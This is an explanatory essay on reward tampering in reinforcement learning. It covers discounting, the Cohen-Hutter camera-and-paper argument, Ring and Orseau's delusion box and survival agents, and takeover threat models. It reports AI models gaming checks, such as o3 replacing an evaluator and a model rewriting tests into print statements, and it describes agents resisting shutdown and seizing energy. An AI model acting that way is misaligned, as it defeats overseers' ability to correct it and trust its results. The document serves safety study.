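# Securing reward at every timestep: how reward bounds and discounting affect an agent's incentive to control its own reward

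## Reward, return and the process that delivers reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems that act repeatedly and receive a number, called the reward, after each action. The designers intend the reward to measure success. Developers have used RL to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind current chatbots.

Reward is a number that some physical device has to produce, so a sufficiently capable system that aims for more reward can either do its task or take control of the device. Researchers call the second option reward tampering, or wireheading. Whether tampering is the better option depends on factors we can partly calculate, such as how likely the attempt is to succeed, how long the ordinary flow of reward would have lasted, how large a single reward can be, and how much weight the system gives to later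 rewards.

### Agents, rewards and returns

RL theory divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and its environment, which is everything else. At each timestep, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and an observation, which is what the agent senses. The observation may cover only a small part of the environment. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a robot in a maze may see only the stretch of corridor in front of it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed.

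The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot observes whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or recharge. Its reward is +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. One policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Recharging brings no immediate reward, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to recharge. The agent therefore needs some way of adding up rewards over time.

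The usual way is the return, a weighted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Then the return G is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + …. Everything after the first term is the whole series multiplied by 0.99, so G = 1 + 0.99G, which gives G = 100. In general, a constant reward of 1 has a return of 1/(1−γ).

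Without discounting, the sum would be infinite. The sum of a reward of one half at every step would also be infinite, so an agent comparing the two streams by their totals could not tell which was better. When γ is below 1 and rewards stay within fixed limits, every return is finite and the agent can compare them.

The figure 1/(1−γ) also roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks, and is then called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight, and the first 300 carry about 95 per cent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on general-purpose RL agents, defines the effective horizon more strictly as the smallest number of steps beyond which the remaining share of the weight falls within a chosen tolerance. With γ = 0.99 and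 a tolerance of 1 per cent, this is 459 steps. The rough figure is simpler to calculate and close enough for most purposes. An agent with γ = 0 is called myopic because it gives weight only to the next reward.

Discounting can be justified by mathematical convenience or by impatience, but Murphy also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the whole interaction ends at the next step. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* likewise translates a discount factor of 0.9 into a 0.1 chance, at any step, that the agent leaves the game. If the agent can't affect that chance, the arithmetic is the same whether γ is a weight on later rewards or the probability that the interaction continues. The distinction matters when the agent can affect it. An agent may be able to reduce a real danger that its reward will stop, for example by guarding its power supply, whereas the weights in its objective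 are part of what it is trying to maximise. It is therefore useful to keep separate symbols, with γ for the weight on later rewards and h, for hazard, for the chance of a real cut-off.

### Where the reward comes from

In the mathematics, the agent simply receives its reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot's own body, because that computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible convention for setting problems, but for an actual machine it is an assumption that can be false. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even the score in a board game has to exist somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with a wide enough range of actions could alter.

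The phrase "reward process" covers all of this machinery. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into the program that computes the reward, the equipment that gathers the program's data and, in many systems, a channel through which users can correct the program. If the program is a model trained on human judgements, an agent can interfere in more places. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the feedback that trains the model, the observations it scores, the code that runs it and the machine register that holds the resulting number. The process can also include people. If a human evaluator gives the reward, an agent could also obtain it by coercing or harming the evaluator, which is why Amodei and colleagues found this case particularly worrying.

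"Reward" can mean two things when a process delivers it to the agent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The two match as long as the process works as its designers hoped. When they differ, an agent built to maximise the reward it receives will pursue the observed reward.

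### Tampering and hacking

Intended and observed reward can differ even when nobody tampers with the reward process. Boat Race is a small grid game in which the player earns reward by moving over arrow tiles around a circuit. Its designers wanted the player to complete laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the game to several language models. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile and never progressed around the circuit. This is an example of reward hacking, since the scoring code rewarded exactly what it was written to reward.

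GPT-5-mini's hacking was not very effective. It averaged an observed reward of about 9, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged about 24 by driving proper laps. The prompts also left out the objective and the reward rules, so the episode is better evidence of what reward hacking looks like than of how well a model can maximise reward.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in reward tampering. A language model in RL training wrote programs, a test function checked them, and the result determined the reward. To have a clean case to study, the experimenters deliberately gave the model write access to the environment where the checks ran. The model rewrote the test function, replacing the checks with print statements that passed whatever it submitted, so it received high scores whether or not the programs worked. Because the experimenters opened this route themselves, the result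 does not show how often a model would find one in a system whose designers had tried to close it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent shuttles between two tiles, its designer can write a better reward function, one that rewards completed laps. But a better reward function does not help by itself if the agent can overwrite it.

Many writers use these terms differently. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both kinds of case. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also uses it as the general term, with "reward gaming" and "reward tampering" as its two sources. *From Rebound to Remedy* counts its rewritten test function as reward hacking too. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, which is more useful here, so "reward hacking" below means only the cases that leave the reward process intact.

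Some cases are hard to classify as hacking or tampering. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, and it blocks its camera. This resembles hacking, because the reward program is unaltered and runs as written. But the camera supplies the program's data, so it is part of the reward process, and Everitt and colleagues count interference with the program's inputs as tampering, just as they do interference with the program itself. Something similar may have happened in Tomato Watering, another of the games that Çağatan and Zhao used, where GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of about 13 but scored only about 3 on a hidden measure of real performance. They consider that gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel. We will follow Everitt and colleagues and call such cases tampering, though with less confidence than for the rewritten test function.

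### Training by reward and planning for reward

"The system maximises reward" can mean two quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A statement about reward can be a statement about training. The system acts, receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. The algorithm takes the reward as an input, but the system itself need not observe the reward, represent it, or have any concept of it. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of an agent that receives reward for picking up trash. It argues that the reward strengthens the agent's routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. The trained agent might then go on tidying without caring about the reward signal.

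Or it can be a statement about what an agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent has a model of the world good enough to predict the reward that would follow from each course of action open to it. It works out the expected return of each (the average over the outcomes it thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities) and takes the course with the highest, so reward is now its target. If its model is accurate, the model includes the computer that runs the reward program, so the plans the agent compares include ones that act through that computer.

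An agent with a trained habit of defeating evaluators can be hard to distinguish, by its behaviour, from an agent that plans for reward. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to solve a programming-contest problem, and o3 replaced the evaluator with a substitute that always returned a perfect score. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) notes that the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests. METR's explanation is that o3 had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward, and that the behaviour carried over. This does not settle what, if anything, o3 was aiming at, because an agent that plans for reward and mistakenly expects some could have produced the same code.

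Textbooks often blur the two senses. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." Blurring them does little harm when the agent is a robot collecting cans. Everitt and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining an RL agent as any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. The theory of reward tampering concerns agents of this kind, which plan in order to obtain reward. Its conclusions apply only if such an agent exists, and researchers disagree about whether training by reward tends to produce one.

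### A standing example

The simplified model below is an example for calculation, and its numbers do not describe any real system.

An agent receives a reward of w, between 0 and 1, at each step for doing its ordinary work. Before each later step, there is a probability h, the hazard, that the reward stops permanently, for example because the operators retire the system or a sensor fails. Instead of working, the agent can try to seize the reward process. If the attempt succeeds, which has probability p, the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step from then on, with no further risk of a cut-off. If it fails, the agent receives no reward from then on.

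| What the agent does | Reward at this step | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Works | w | With probability h the reward stops for good; otherwise the agent chooses again |
| Tries to seize the reward process and succeeds (probability p) | 1 | 1 at every step, with no hazard |
| Tries to seize the reward process and fails (probability 1−p) | 0 | 0 at every step |

An agent that works can still try later, for as long as the reward lasts, and p is the same whenever it tries. The agent knows w, h and p. It ranks its options by expected return with discount factor γ, unless it is given another objective. The maximum of 1 limits the reward at a single step, not the value of the whole stream.

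Several of these assumptions are crude, and they bias the model in different directions. Assuming perfect security after a successful seizure overstates the value of tampering, because a real agent in control of its reward process would still have to maintain hardware and might face people trying to take the process back. Assuming permanent ruin after a failed attempt understates that value, because operators who catch a system interfering with its tests may repair the tests and keep running the system. The model also leaves out partial tampering, such as a small, unnoticed adjustment to one sensor, and the agent can lower h only by seizing the whole process.

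## Why an agent might aim at the reward signal and not at what it stands for

The agent in the running example already knows that seizing the reward process would bring it a reward of 1 at every step, but a real agent would have to learn this. If every reward it had received followed useful work, it might reasonably conclude that reward comes from doing the work, and it would then have no reason to take over a sensor. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would also consider a second explanation, that reward follows the signal, then test the two against each other and find that the second is correct.

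### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. Some designers want an agent that makes the world better. They point a camera at the box, run the image through software that reads the number, and give the agent the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

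Cohen and colleagues assume the box is perfect to rule out a badly chosen reward, like the one in Boat Race, as the cause of what follows. The intended reward is exactly what the designers want, and the observed reward matches it whenever the equipment works normally.

In an article for The Conversation, they describe an agent asking whether future rewards will match the number on the box or the number the camera captures. They call the first possibility the distal model, because the box is relatively far from the agent's computation, and the second the proximal model. The agent could also consider other points in the same chain, such as the number sent down the wire after the software reads the image.

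If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, so both models fit every past reward. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities the new observation had under each. Here that ratio is always 1, so more data of the same kind won't change the odds.

The agent can learn more by making the two numbers differ, for example by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera.

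| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The agent receives 1, so the distal model's prediction was wrong. Every version of this experiment would have the same result, because the software that delivers the reward gets its input from the camera. Cohen and colleagues therefore hold that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself is what satisfied the designers.

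The test shows which plans bring the agent reward, not that the designers wanted high camera readings. The agent could keep a version of the distal model in which reward equals the number on the box except when paper blocks the camera. But that version also predicts a reward of 1 when the paper is there, so an agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward will choose the paper under either model.

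A good deal depends on the outcome. An agent that was certain of the distal model would try to raise the number on the box, and since the box is accurate, it would be trying to improve the world. After the test it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera. (Getting from there to catastrophe takes two further assumptions, that lasting control is achievable and that a very advanced agent would beat the people resisting it.)

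The argument up to this point relies on four assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so pays for information when the information is worth the price.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias in favour of the distal model.
4. Testing one model against the other is cheap.

### Looking for the source of reward

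Cohen defended the assumption about forming hypotheses on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagined an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess in the first few rounds what might earn reward, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds. His follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, adds the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it formed hypotheses about the source of the depression at least as well as the therapist does.

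These examples make it plausible that a capable agent can work out how its environment behaves. The assumption also makes the stronger claim that the agent wants to find the source of reward in order to get more of it. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes this claim with its example of an agent that learns from reward to tidy up and then cares about tidiness. Similarly, a person can understand how a drug produces pleasure and still not want to take it.

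Cohen replies that in some tasks an agent has to learn from reward what counts as success. In the video games, an agent that tries to learn what causes success, and measures success by reward, behaves just like one that tries to learn what causes reward. He thinks an agent that does well across many environments must therefore be able to optimise reward deliberately, and that it would discover the strategy works elsewhere too. He accepts that this doesn't hold for every task, since a program could collect reward at chess better than any human while trying only to win.

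He also thinks the disagreement is partly verbal. Where others would say a program "just wants to win at chess", he would say it believes that reward comes from winning at chess, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent. On this reading, the tidying agent is convinced of a distal model, and the question is whether a capable agent would be convinced of one too.

The translation works while the box and the camera agree, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour once something accidentally blocks the camera. An agent with a mistaken belief about reward would see the unexpected 1 and revise its belief, while an agent that cares about tidiness would learn something about cameras but have no reason to change its behaviour. So the assumption does need an agent that plans for reward, and the video games show only that some tasks favour such an agent.

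### What a test is worth

A rational agent doesn't always test which of two hypotheses is true. In Cohen's example, the test isn't worthwhile because one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. The agent should run the test if the hypotheses are comparably plausible, testing sacrifices little reward, and it will be acting for a long time.

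A small calculation shows how these things trade off. Suppose ordinary work earns the agent 0.7 per step. Testing the models takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and receive 1 at every later step. Otherwise it goes back to earning 0.7. Let q be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model and N the number of steps it cares about, all weighted equally. Then

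- without the test, the agent expects 0.7N;
- with the test, it expects (N − 1)(0.7 + 0.3q).

The test is worth making when 0.3q(N − 1) is greater than 0.7. For an agent that cares about five steps, q has to be above 0.58. For 100 steps it has to be above about 0.024, and for 10,000 steps above about 0.00023, or 1 in 4,300. These figures assume that nobody takes the paper away. Even so, an agent that looks far enough ahead has reason to test an explanation it considers very unlikely, so it need not suspect the truth from the start.

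Cohen does not think rational planning of this kind is inevitable. "I've designed an agent for which this assumption fails," he told Hear This Idea. His pessimistic agent keeps a range of models that fit its experience reasonably well, and it judges each plan by whichever model predicts the least reward. Some plausible model usually predicts that an untried plan will end badly, so the agent tends to avoid experiments, including the one with the paper. The design is theoretical and highly idealised, but it shows that an agent can learn and act sensibly without valuing information in the usual way.

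Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce the usual kind of planner unless somebody makes a special effort to avoid it. That seems right as a default, since an agent that never tests its doubts gives up reward it could have had. It also means designers could choose to break this assumption.

### The agent's starting bias

Since past rewards fit both models equally well, the value of q before the test depends on the agent's inductive bias, meaning how plausible it finds each hypothesis before it has any evidence. A common principle gives simpler hypotheses more weight. In one formal version, each extra bit in the program needed to express a hypothesis halves its weight, so a hypothesis that takes 30 more bits than its rival starts out about a billion times less likely. In the example above, the agent would have to care about more than two billion steps for testing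 that hypothesis to be worthwhile.

Cohen thinks a chess program would have a bias like this. For an agent that has only ever encountered chess positions, "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis. The alternative, that a computer on a planet is simulating a chess game and reward arrives when the computer records a win, is far longer. A rational agent would spend no time on it, so the assumption fails and the program goes on playing chess.

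An agent that works in the physical world, by contrast, needs to understand cameras and computers for its ordinary tasks, so it already has the parts to build the proximal model, and the extra complexity is small. Cohen also expects developers to give many advanced agents a ready-made model of the world, much as they now start from pre-trained models. An agent can sometimes do useful work in a toy world. AlphaTensor, for example, searched a restricted space of mathematical expressions for faster ways to multiply matrices. But a person had to notice that the toy problem mattered, and Cohen argues that once an agent can find such problems better than its operators can, they will have little reason to confine it to a toy world.

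He adds in the follow-up essay that an agent which dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and would perform worse as a result. This argument is less convincing, because the two models agree in every ordinary situation, so an agent that ignored only the proximal one would do its intended work just as well. However, it would be difficult to produce a bias that narrow.

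One of the podcast's hosts suggested that, during training, the designers could put paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen asked how the agent would receive that message. If the designers press a button that marks a reward as invalid, the distal model stays the same, but the proximal model becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which fits all the data, including the marked examples. An agent that accepted the amended model could still gain by covering the camera if it also kept people away from the button.

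Cohen did not dismiss the idea altogether. Each such move makes the proximal model slightly more complicated without changing the distal model, and enough of them might lead the agent to ignore the proximal model entirely. He said he would like to see people work out whether this is reasonable. Under the halving rule, a marker that adds three bits to the proximal model divides that model's weight by eight, so designers would need many markers that the agent could not summarise in one short rule.

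### Agents that cannot run the test

Testing the signal with a sheet of paper would lose the agent little reward, and Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent could usually find a similarly easy test in other settings. Chess is again an exception, because a player with twenty or so legal moves can hardly arrange for the computer to record a win that didn't happen on the board. An agent with a wide range of actions has many more ways to separate a signal from its source, and designers can block only the ones they think of. The agent could also get some of the same evidence by accident, for example if a smear on the lens made the software read 0.3 as 0.8. The assumption that testing loses little reward is weaker for myopic agents, because a single lost step is a large part of everything they care about.

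Cohen concedes in the essay that the original argument also needs to assume that the agent can test which model is right, not only that a test would lose it little reward. An agent that knows it no longer receives rewards after training still tries to maximise the reward it would have received, but it can never find out which model is right.

Cohen argues that such an agent should optimise an average of the two models, weighted by their probabilities. In the box and camera example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect that setup, while also working to raise the number on the box. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither aim outweighs the other, and a sufficiently capable agent might nearly achieve both. The agent still tampers with its reward, but this outcome is much better than the original one.

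The essay also gives rough odds that each assumption fails for very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the problem. Cohen deliberately made these odds more optimistic than his real views. He allowed a 40 per cent chance that rational planning fails in at least 40 per cent of such agents, a 25 per cent chance that the absence of bias fails in at least 35 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that cheap testing fails in at least 30 per cent. He allowed only a 10 per cent chance that the assumption that agents form hypotheses about reward fails in at least 5 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, and critiques such as *Reward is not the optimization target* most directly dispute this last assumption, which he considers the safest of the four.

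### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) had earlier reached a similar conclusion formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, without asking what the agent believes reward means. They modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, which Hutter treats as the agent's task in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his own account of the framework. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in a precise sense, as Hibbard (2011) recounts in *Model-based Utility Functions*, but no computer could carry out the full calculation.

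Ring and Orseau gave their agents a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs. The rest of the world, which they call the inner environment, produces an observation, which passes through the box before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program for the box to run. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

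A reinforcement learning agent observes both a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the world. The agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the other information unchanged, so it deceives itself only about its reward.

When would it do so? Let P be the agent's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of not using it, both per step:

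- If the agent tries to use the box, it receives 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't. This is worth at least P.
- If it doesn't try, it receives r̄ on average when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't. This is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once P > Pr̄ + 1 − P. Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r̄) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold rises from 0.67 at r̄ = 0.5 to 0.91 at r̄ = 0.9, so an agent that does well at its ordinary work needs to be more confident before it switches.

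The comparison is deliberately biased against choosing the box, since it assumes that the agent would earn a perfect reward in any world without one. The formula therefore gives the point by which the agent must have switched, and it may well switch sooner. If ordinary work earned r̄ whether or not a box existed, the agent would prefer the box as soon as P exceeded r̄, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

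P is a belief that the agent can raise by exploring, whereas the seizure probability p in the standing example is fixed. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as necessary, and their conclusion depends largely on this assumption. An agent that never came across the box, or whose designers had hidden it well, would stay below the threshold.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard agrees that they are not complete proofs. He also points out that the reasoning does not depend on how AIXI assigns probabilities.

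Agents that don't receive a reward can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent with a fixed goal, where the agent's observations determine whether it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the box could produce the right observations in three steps, while actually reaching the goal would take ten. Using the box is worth at least P/8 and actually reaching the goal is worth at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/128. The incentive comes from defining success by what the agent observes, and reward is one example of that.

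### An agent that does not rely on the box

Ring and Orseau found one agent that behaved as they wanted, the knowledge-seeking agent. It starts with a large set of candidate environments and tries to rule out as many as it can, so it values observations that it could not have predicted.

The box is a poor source of such observations. If the agent writes a program that outputs a string of 1s, it knows in advance that it will see 1s. Using the box can teach the agent that its environment contains a box, but many environments do, and the box's output can't help it tell them apart. To do that, it needs to see the inner environment, which the box hides. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box, though it may occasionally experiment with it. They argue this for an ideal version of the agent that already knows how its environment behaves, and they expect a learning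 version to act similarly.

Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the agent may prefer the real environment if the box's programs can't generate every observation at random with equal probability and the agent can't already predict the environment. The agent would have more reason to choose a box that could produce pure static, because static is always unpredictable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly reports that noise in the environment distracts agents that seek unpredictable inputs. It also describes a variant that seeks information about which environment it is in, and so has less reason to watch noise.

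Hibbard also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent is very specialised. It resists the box because its only goal is to learn, and most people who build an agent want it to do something else.

### How the two arguments compare

Both arguments assume that the agent chooses its actions to maximise the number it receives, and that the reward process is part of the world it can affect. Neither depends on designers choosing a bad reward. The sheet of paper in front of the camera is a simple delusion box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a later version of the formalism, distinguishes an inner reward from the observed reward and represents tampering as a function from the first to the second. The sheet of paper with a 1 on it is then the function that returns 1 for every inner reward.

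The two arguments differ in what the agent has to find out. Ring and Orseau's agent values the reward it receives by definition, so it is uncertain only about whether a suitable mechanism exists. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this type, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent set its reward to the largest feasible number, about 10¹⁶. It accurately describes wireheading there as "almost by definition" the most rational choice. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that may well believe reward comes from the state of the world, and they explain how it could discover otherwise. Their argument is therefore more informative about an agent that learns. It also gives designers more places to intervene, since they might change how the agent plans, what it finds plausible or what it can test.

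The arguments also differ in whether other people can respond to the agent's tampering. Ring and Orseau assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment has no access to the program in the delusion box, so nothing in the world can react to what the agent has done to its inputs. Their agent acts as if its sole task were to survive only in a later part of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In the 2022 argument, the designers can see the piece of paper in front of the camera, and they can take it down or switch the agent off.

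## Maximising the probability of reward at every timestep

Once an agent has put a 1 in front of its camera, it can gain more only by making sure the 1 stays there. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that such an agent would never stop trying to increase "the probability that the camera sees a 1 forevermore". Whether this follows from the agent's objective depends on which probability we mean and what the agent must give up to increase it.

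### Which probability the agent maximises

Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1. The expected reward at step t is then just the probability that the reward at step t is 1, which we can write as P(rₜ = 1). Expected values add up even when the rewards depend on one another, so the expected return is

E[G] = P(r₀ = 1) + γP(r₁ = 1) + γ²P(r₂ = 1) + …

An agent that maximises expected return therefore maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of reward at each timestep. "Maximising the probability of reward at every timestep" is shorthand for this. There may be no plan that maximises every one of these probabilities, because raising one may lower another. The weights determine which trade-offs the agent accepts.

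It is easy to confuse this objective with maximising the probability that every reward arrives, or the probability that at least one does. Here are three plans that each last 1,000 steps, with no discounting:

| Plan | Expected total reward | Chance that every reward arrives | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: each step pays with probability 0.99, independently of the others | 990 | about 0.00004 | almost exactly 1 |
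| B: equal chances of paying at every step and of never paying | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: pays at the first step and never again | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises expected return chooses A. An agent that maximises the probability of reward at every timestep chooses B, and one that maximises the probability of at least one reward chooses C, by a tiny margin over A. The second agent has no reason to protect its future rewards once it has missed a reward, and neither does the third once it has received one. The first agent has reason to protect its future rewards in either case.

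If a cut-off is permanent, as in the running example, maximising expected return and maximising the chance of reward at every timestep usually favour the same actions. Reward can arrive at step 500 only if it has arrived at every earlier step, so lowering the hazard improves both. In that setting, Cohen and Hutter's "forevermore" usually makes no difference to which actions are best.

The two differ again over an infinite future. If the hazard stays constant, the probability that the reward never stops is zero, even if the hazard is only one in a billion. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward faces this problem, because a stream of 1s that ends permanently averages to 0. The agent needs the hazard to keep falling. If the hazard started at 0.001 and halved at every step, for example, the reward would have about a 99.8 per cent chance of never stopping. When a host of Hear This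 Idea asked whether the argument depends on the agent adding up its rewards, Cohen replied that averaging them would make little difference. In this model, averaging gives the agent even more reason to keep improving its defences.

When rewards can also fall between 0 and 1, the agent maximises a sum of expected rewards instead of a sum of probabilities. It would then prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.9 to an 85 per cent chance of 1. But an agent that controls the signal has no reason to give itself 0.9 instead of 1, so the simpler version, with rewards of only 0 or 1, describes its behaviour well once it has seized control of the signal.

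### What is left to gain

In the standing example, a successful seizure removes the hazard completely. To see what the agent would do if it didn't, suppose the agent already receives 1 at every step but still faces a hazard h before each later step. Let V be its expected return. It receives 1 now, and with probability 1−h it will be in the same position one step later, so

V = 1 + γ(1−h)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1−h)).

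With no hazard, the return would be 1/(1−γ). The difference between the two is the most that any further protection could be worth:

shortfall = γh / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−h))).

With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and the shortfall looks like this:

| Hazard per step | Expected return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9901 | 0.0099 |

Each tenfold reduction in the hazard cuts the shortfall roughly tenfold. The shortfall never reaches zero while any hazard remains, so an agent that strictly maximises its return can always gain from more protection. How much it can gain depends heavily on γ.

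The agent's incentive to control its reward also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Here the agent gets 1 while the reward lasts and 0 after a cut-off. If the designers instead used rewards from −1 to 0, and a cut-off still counted as 0, the agent would do no better by controlling its reward than by being switched off. It would then have no reason to guard a reward process it had seized, and it would have a reason to get itself switched off whenever its ordinary work gave it a reward below 0.

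### Why the agent would want so much energy

Cohen and Hutter go from this small but permanent incentive to competition with humanity for energy. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent can always use more energy to lower the hazard a little further.
2. Nothing in the agent's objective makes energy costly.
3. Some course of action available to the agent would give it control of that energy.
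4. The agent would win a contest against people trying to stop it.

The last two premises correspond to the fifth and sixth assumptions of the 2022 argument, whose first four led the agent to focus on the signal.

In support of the first premise, The Conversation mentions asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as things that could damage the camera. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the agent could settle for something less ambitious, such as sealing itself in a room with its piece of paper. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen replied. He said that the agent would act if it could reduce its chance of failing to receive maximal reward for the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

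Even such a small improvement could be worth a lot to an agent that doesn't discount. If the agent received one reward per second and would lose them all if it failed, the improvement would be worth about 28 million rewards.

The second premise is that if an agent only picks actions to maximise reward, energy matters to it only as a means of getting reward. People tend to feel that using a lot of energy is bad, and they would stop strengthening a camera's defences long before this point. Cohen told Hear This Idea that it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

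Cohen's fifth assumption is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could probably take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover how. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game. Here the game is over energy, which the agent wants to use to build a fortress around its reward process and people want to use partly to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* also concludes that the agent would leave no energy for activities like growing food.

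Changing the number in its computer's memory would be much easier for the agent than taking over the world. But Cohen argues that the operators might notice and shut the agent down the next day, so it would expect only a short run of high rewards. To get close to the maximum return, it would also need to stop people from restoring the memory cell, turning off the computer or running a different program on it.

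The other host asked whether the argument depended entirely on the risk of interference, since even an agent that pursued exactly what its designers wanted might seek power if somebody could stop it. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced that reward depends on the number on the magic box might seek power to make sure the world goes well. Because the box is accurate, that behaviour would be good by assumption. He contrasted this with an example in which a person reports how satisfied they are. An agent that believed its reward depended on the person's actual satisfaction would have a reason not to take over the world, since the person might object, but an agent that cared only about the report would not have that reason. The incentive to secure reward can therefore exist without tampering, but tampering disconnects what the agent secures from what people want.

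### An agent that only needs to survive

Ring and Orseau also concluded that an agent in control of its reward would devote itself to protecting that control, though their argument doesn't involve energy. In the second half of their paper, the agent still has a delusion box, but its program now sits inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent can therefore die, in the sense that something could change its program so that it no longer pursues reward.

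They compare this agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. To keep the comparison simple, they allow only two programs. One is the original reinforcement learning agent. The other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0.

The agent sets the box to give it a reward of 1 as long as its original program is running. If the simpleton replaces that program, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives a reward at exactly the steps when its program is intact, so maximising the sum of probabilities of reward is the same as maximising the sum of probabilities of survival. Ring and Orseau conclude that a reinforcement learning agent that already knows how its environment works would behave exactly like a survival agent. They expect a learning agent to do the same in the limit, but do not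 prove it.

The equivalence depends on the delusion box. Without it, the agent would have to do its task as well as stay intact to receive rewards. Similarly, the knowledge-seeking agent has to preserve its program to keep learning, but it doesn't learn anything just by staying intact, so it can't be reduced to a survival agent.

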